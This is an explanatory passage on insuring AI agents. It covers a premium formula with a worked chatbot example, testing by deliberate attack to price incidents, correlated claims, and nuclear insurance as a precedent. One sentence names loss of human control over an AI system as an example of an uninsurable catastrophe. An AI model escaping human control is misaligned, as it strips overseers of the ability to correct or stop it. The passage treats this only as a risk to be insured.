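premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms together give the expected loss. Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per use, and exposure is the number of uses. The next three adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the customer's business, and the chance of many claims at once.

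Suppose a company expects 5 million conversations with its chatbot, 2 in every million cause an incident, and each incident costs $40,000. The expected loss is $400,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1.5 for a risky line of business, and by 1.2 to allow for many claims at once, which gives $576,000. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $640,000.

The model's pretraining loss does not appear in the formula. The probability comes from tests of the customer's own system under realistic conditions, and Trout and colleagues would deliberately attack that system to estimate how expensive an incident could be. They prefer tests to claims records because AI is changing fast. By their figures, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so by the end of a one-year policy agents could be doing tasks eight times as long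 as when the insurer set the price.

The accumulation term is the hardest to estimate, and 1.2 could be far too low. The insurer with 9,000 customers and three suppliers collects enough in an average year to pay 90 claims, but may suddenly need to pay 3,000.

### Whether private insurers can cover a catastrophe

Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030. Thousands of companies use such agents, so insurers can pool the losses from ordinary mistakes. They can use low limits and exclusions to control their exposure to shocks that hit many companies at once. A catastrophe costing tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not overwhelm them. For losses above roughly $50 billion, Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover. Their examples of such losses are terrorism with biological weapons and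 the loss of human control over an AI system.

Supporters of AI insurance most often cite nuclear power as a precedent. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) recounts that American companies were long reluctant to invest in nuclear power because a rare accident could do enormous damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators responsible for accidents regardless of fault and combined private insurance with a government guarantee. Trout and colleagues describe a version in which insurers pay about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

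Insurers also priced nuclear risk better than one might expect from so little data. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. A later study found that the insurers were right to within an order of magnitude. That is impressive for such a new technology, but an error of that size could still make prices several times too high or too low.

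Nuclear insurance is a weaker precedent for AI insurance than it first appears. Insurers' engineers could inspect each reactor, and accidents did not depend on someone looking for weaknesses in those inspections. The government also backed the insurers. If the same layers of coverage applied to an AI disaster costing $100 billion, private insurers and the industry would pay about $13.5 billion, and the government would pay the remaining $86.5 billion.

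Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, accepts that the state must cover strictly uninsurable risks, but argues that clear legal responsibility and compulsory insurance would still encourage companies to study the dangers and design safer systems. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, for the few companies that build the most advanced models. He does not expect the companies to set one up unprompted, so governments would probably have to require it.

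Such an insurer could not rely on the law of large numbers, because a handful of developers is too small a pool. It would have to inspect its members closely and make them reduce the risk. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators created a similar mutual and an institute that trains and inspects them. Serious incidents then became much rarer, though better technology and government regulation may also have contributed.

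Catastrophe bonds could raise more money from investors, but they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and investors would still want an estimate of the risk first. A government guarantee can operate without a good estimate because taxpayers can cover unforeseen losses. But to charge AI companies for the guarantee, the government would need the same forecast that private insurers lack.
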